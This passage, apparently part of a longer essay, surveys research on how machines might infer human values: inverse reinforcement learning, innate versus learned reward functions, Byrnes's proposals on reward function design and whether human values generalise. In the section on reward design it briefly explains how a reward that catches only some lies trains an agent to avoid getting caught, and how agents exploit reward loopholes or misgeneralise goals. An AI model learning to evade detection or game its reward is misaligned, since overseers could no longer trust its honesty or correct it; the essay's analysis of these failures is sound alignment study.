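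This kind of inference also has limits. It is easy to predict that people would hate a catastrophe, because it would destroy so much that they care about, but harder to predict how much they would give up to make one slightly less likely. It is harder still to predict what people want for its own sake. De Font-Reaulx mentions people who want Liverpool to score, and no amount of information about Miriam's health would reveal whether she is one of them.

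Conditioned reinforcement creates a further difficulty, because people can come to value something for itself that they first valued only as a means. Someone who starts drinking coffee to stay awake may come to like coffee itself. An observer who knew only their original reason would then wrongly predict that decaf was worthless to them. The formula can allow for this by giving coffee a positive r, but the observer would need to know that the change had happened.

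De Font-Reaulx leaves open what a machine should do about wants based on false beliefs. In his example, someone wants to smoke only because they believe it is nearly harmless. The machine could predict that they will ask for a cigarette, but that prediction would not determine whether it should fetch one.

### Knowing what someone wants and wanting it

Similarity and reasons both help a machine infer values that people already have. The research on cues, plastic discs and self-set goals is about how people acquire values, so it does not establish how machines should infer them. Suppose a child wants plastic discs because another child received some. A machine can find out that the child wants discs by offering one, without going through the same process itself. If it did go through that process, it might come to want the discs too and compete with the child for them.

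Knowing how people acquire ends can still improve a machine's assumptions. For instance, an observer who knows that means can become ends is less likely to misjudge the coffee drinker. The machine can benefit from knowing about this process without learning in the same way itself.

The term "reward function" is ambiguous when applied to people. Butlin (2021) points out in *AI Alignment and Human Reward* that people value things in several ways, and that a machine could try to learn any of them. It might learn what people choose, what they say they want, what they enjoy, or what values their brains assign to actions. These can differ, as when an addict chooses a drug while wishing not to want it.

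Butlin uses "reward function" for only one of these, an innate tendency to treat certain things as valuable when learning. Rigoli's use is broader and includes acquired incentives. In Butlin's sense, food belongs to the reward function but ice cream does not, because people have to learn to value it. IRL usually infers something closer to these learned preferences.

It is not obvious that a machine should aim for the innate reward function. A life full of innate rewards would probably include food, friendship and, if making progress is rewarding, learning. But direct stimulation of the brain might provide just as much reward, and many philosophers would deny that a life of such stimulation was good. Butlin also doubts that people have a single reward function. The brain seems to use several systems to learn values, and each might have its own reward function.

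Evidence about how people acquire their ultimate goals is more relevant to another engineering problem, that of building a machine that cares about people's welfare for its own sake.

### Are human values neglected evidence?

Some researchers in AI alignment, which tries to make AI systems pursue what people want, think their field has neglected the human evidence on this problem. Many people care about others, and some care about objects such as diamonds. Something that happened during their lives must have produced these values, so there is a working mechanism to discover. By contrast, nobody knows whether an idealised mathematical agent could come to value diamonds. *Alignment via prosocial brain algorithms* similarly urges researchers to find out why people trust some other people, instead of treating that trust as a black box.

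This is a good reason to study people, but it does not guarantee that the mechanism will work in machines. In discussion of that proposal, a critic objected that there is a "pretty massive" gap between behaviour that people evolve or learn early and the hard part of alignment. Others point out that people tend to behave well towards those with similar power, and much less well towards animals. Supporters reply that vegans exist, so an intelligent being can care about much weaker ones. That is true, but many people are indifferent to animals, and engineers would need to know why some people care and others don't.

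Another objection is that people have empathy mainly because evolution selected for it over many generations, which engineers cannot easily repeat. Supporters answer that evolution explains why people have empathy but not how a brain produces it, and that engineers built aeroplanes without re-evolving birds. This reply is reasonable, but evolution may also have set the strength of each innate drive, and those strengths could matter a great deal, as the size of the thirst penalty did in the simulation of hunger and thirst.

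Critics also argue that the emphasis on learning is inconsistent with the heritability of many values. Supporters accept that genes have a large influence, but argue that they must act mainly through learning, because the genome has only about 3 billion base pairs and cannot specify everything in an adult brain. Critics reply that it doesn't have to, because genes can rely on dependable features of the world, such as gravity and the presence of other people, to build specific abilities and motives. Both sides agree that people have innate drives and that they learn, so they mainly disagree about how specific those drives are.

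People may also treat one another well for social reasons. *Alignment is social* (2025) describes the basic alignment problem of human societies as getting self-interested people to act in ways that are good for others. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues observe that social norms and institutions shape human behaviour but do not constrain AI systems in the same way. If so, someone may behave well in a new job partly because of colleagues, managers and the law. A machine that copied the person's values but faced none of these pressures might behave worse.

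### Designing an innate reward function

In *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, Byrnes says he thinks the innate reward function is the part of the brain that most needs explaining. He estimates that a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning typically spends a few paragraphs on what the reward should be and the rest on how to maximise it. He sees the same imbalance in neuroscience, where researchers interested in AI mostly study how the brain learns from rewards. They pay far less attention to the hypothalamus and brainstem, which he thinks largely determine what is rewarding.

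A small change to the reward can greatly change what a system learns. AlphaZero, a program that taught itself to play board games, received +1 for winning and −1 for losing. With the signs reversed, it would have become extremely good at losing. It can also be hard to write a reward function that captures what its designer intended. For example, a reward function meant to penalise lying, but able to detect only some lies, will in practice penalise getting caught.

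People sometimes behave honestly and kindly when nobody can catch them, so Byrnes asks what their innate reward function does differently. In *Reward Function Design*, he suggests that part of the answer is generalisation that happens before the reward. In his simplest example, evolution could give people an innate penalty for seeing a spider, but a spider hidden behind the sofa gives no simple visual signal.

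Under the Rescorla-Wagner rule, an aversion that generalises to a new situation fades if that situation brings no penalty. Suppose someone has learned to value a visible spider at −1, and a hidden one starts at −0.8 because the situations are similar. If hidden spiders bring no penalty, a learning rate of 0.2 removes a fifth of the remaining value each time. After ten hidden spiders, the value is about −0.09, and the person hardly minds them. Byrnes proposes that the brain instead learns to predict the penalty, and that this prediction can itself trigger one. If the thought of a hidden spider brings a penalty of 0.8 each time, the hidden spider's value stays at −0.8.

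He thinks compassion works in much the same way. A predictor in the brain learns about other people only when they are physically present. It still responds to the thought of a distant friend in pain, so the thought is unpleasant, and people do not gradually learn that absent friends don't matter. The simulated agent that internalised its caregiver's approval worked similarly, and its loops around the grid show the risk of learning from mistaken predictions.

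Byrnes describes a related dilemma. If an agent keeps adjusting its desires to fit its reward, it may learn to exploit loopholes in the reward function. If it stops, its desires may generalise in ways the designer did not intend, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. For example, many people avoid addictive drugs because they don't want to become addicted, even though taking the drug would be rewarding. They are acting sensibly by their own standards, but a designer who had written their reward function would find them no longer following it. This can happen without demonstrations, which is another reason not to blame demonstrations for every failure to generalise.

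Byrnes illustrates how much better people learn by comparing a learner driver, who needs little instruction and about a week of practice, with self-driving cars, which took dozens of experts, 15 years and $5 billion. Commenters objected that the learner also has evolved vision and movement, years of everyday experience, and roads that engineers have redesigned for human drivers over a century. One commenter doubted that reward functions explain much of the gap. That doubt seems right, and the same objection applies to many comparisons between people and machines.

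*The Reward Problem* takes nearly the opposite view, arguing that researchers should stop writing reward functions by hand. It cites the "bitter lesson", Richard Sutton's observation that general methods using more computing power tend to beat methods that build in human knowledge. Byrnes has responded to the similar suggestion that a computer could search for good reward functions. He accepts that people will need trial and error to set the strength of different drives. But a search can succeed only if some of the candidates are good, and he thinks researchers do not yet know how to construct a set that includes good ones. He says his own account of compassion also needs much more experimental evidence.

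### Do people's values generalise well?

The argument from human learning works only if the goals people learn generalise well. When an observer infers what someone else wants, the correct answer is what that person actually wants, so researchers can test the observer's predictions by asking the person or letting them choose. The participants who predicted the blob monster's moves in new landscapes passed a test of this kind, although they had a lot of help.

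People are probably worse at predicting someone's views when that person's priorities change with the subject. *Data for IRL* compares a debate about nuclear disarmament with one about Covid-19 restrictions. Safety matters in both, but in different ways, and personal freedom matters mainly in the second. An IRL method that observed someone discussing disarmament would therefore learn little about their view of lockdowns, and a human observer might not learn much more. A commenter on that article doubted that such differences are a major obstacle for IRL, and thought that people's poor planning and false beliefs were much harder to deal with.

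Generalising well is harder to define for a person's own ends. One standard is reproduction, since evolution shaped the innate rewards. By that standard, people generalised badly when they invented contraception, but few would regard this as a failure of their values. Another standard is whether later generations approve. *Data for IRL* remarks that people today would be unhappy with a powerful AI that followed the values of 1522, and that people in future may feel the same about one that followed today's values. But this does not show whether people in 1522 generalised their values badly or later generations simply had different ones.

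Agreement between people is also a poor standard. Almost everyone thinks it is wrong to hurt other people unnecessarily, but people disagree about whether this applies to animals. If engineers trained several copies of a machine on similar data and the copies disagreed this much about a new question, they would probably call the training unreliable. Human disagreement is harder to interpret, because people have different experiences and beliefs, and may have started with different goals. Wynn and colleagues avoided the issue by averaging the ratings of 20 people, so a learner did well if it matched the average, even where individuals disagreed.

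Designers can check a machine's learned reward against what they meant it to learn, but people have no designer whose intentions could set the standard, so we can't test in the same way whether their own goals have generalised correctly. The fairest comparison would be to have people and machines predict what the same other person would prefer in an unfamiliar situation, then check both predictions against that person's answer.
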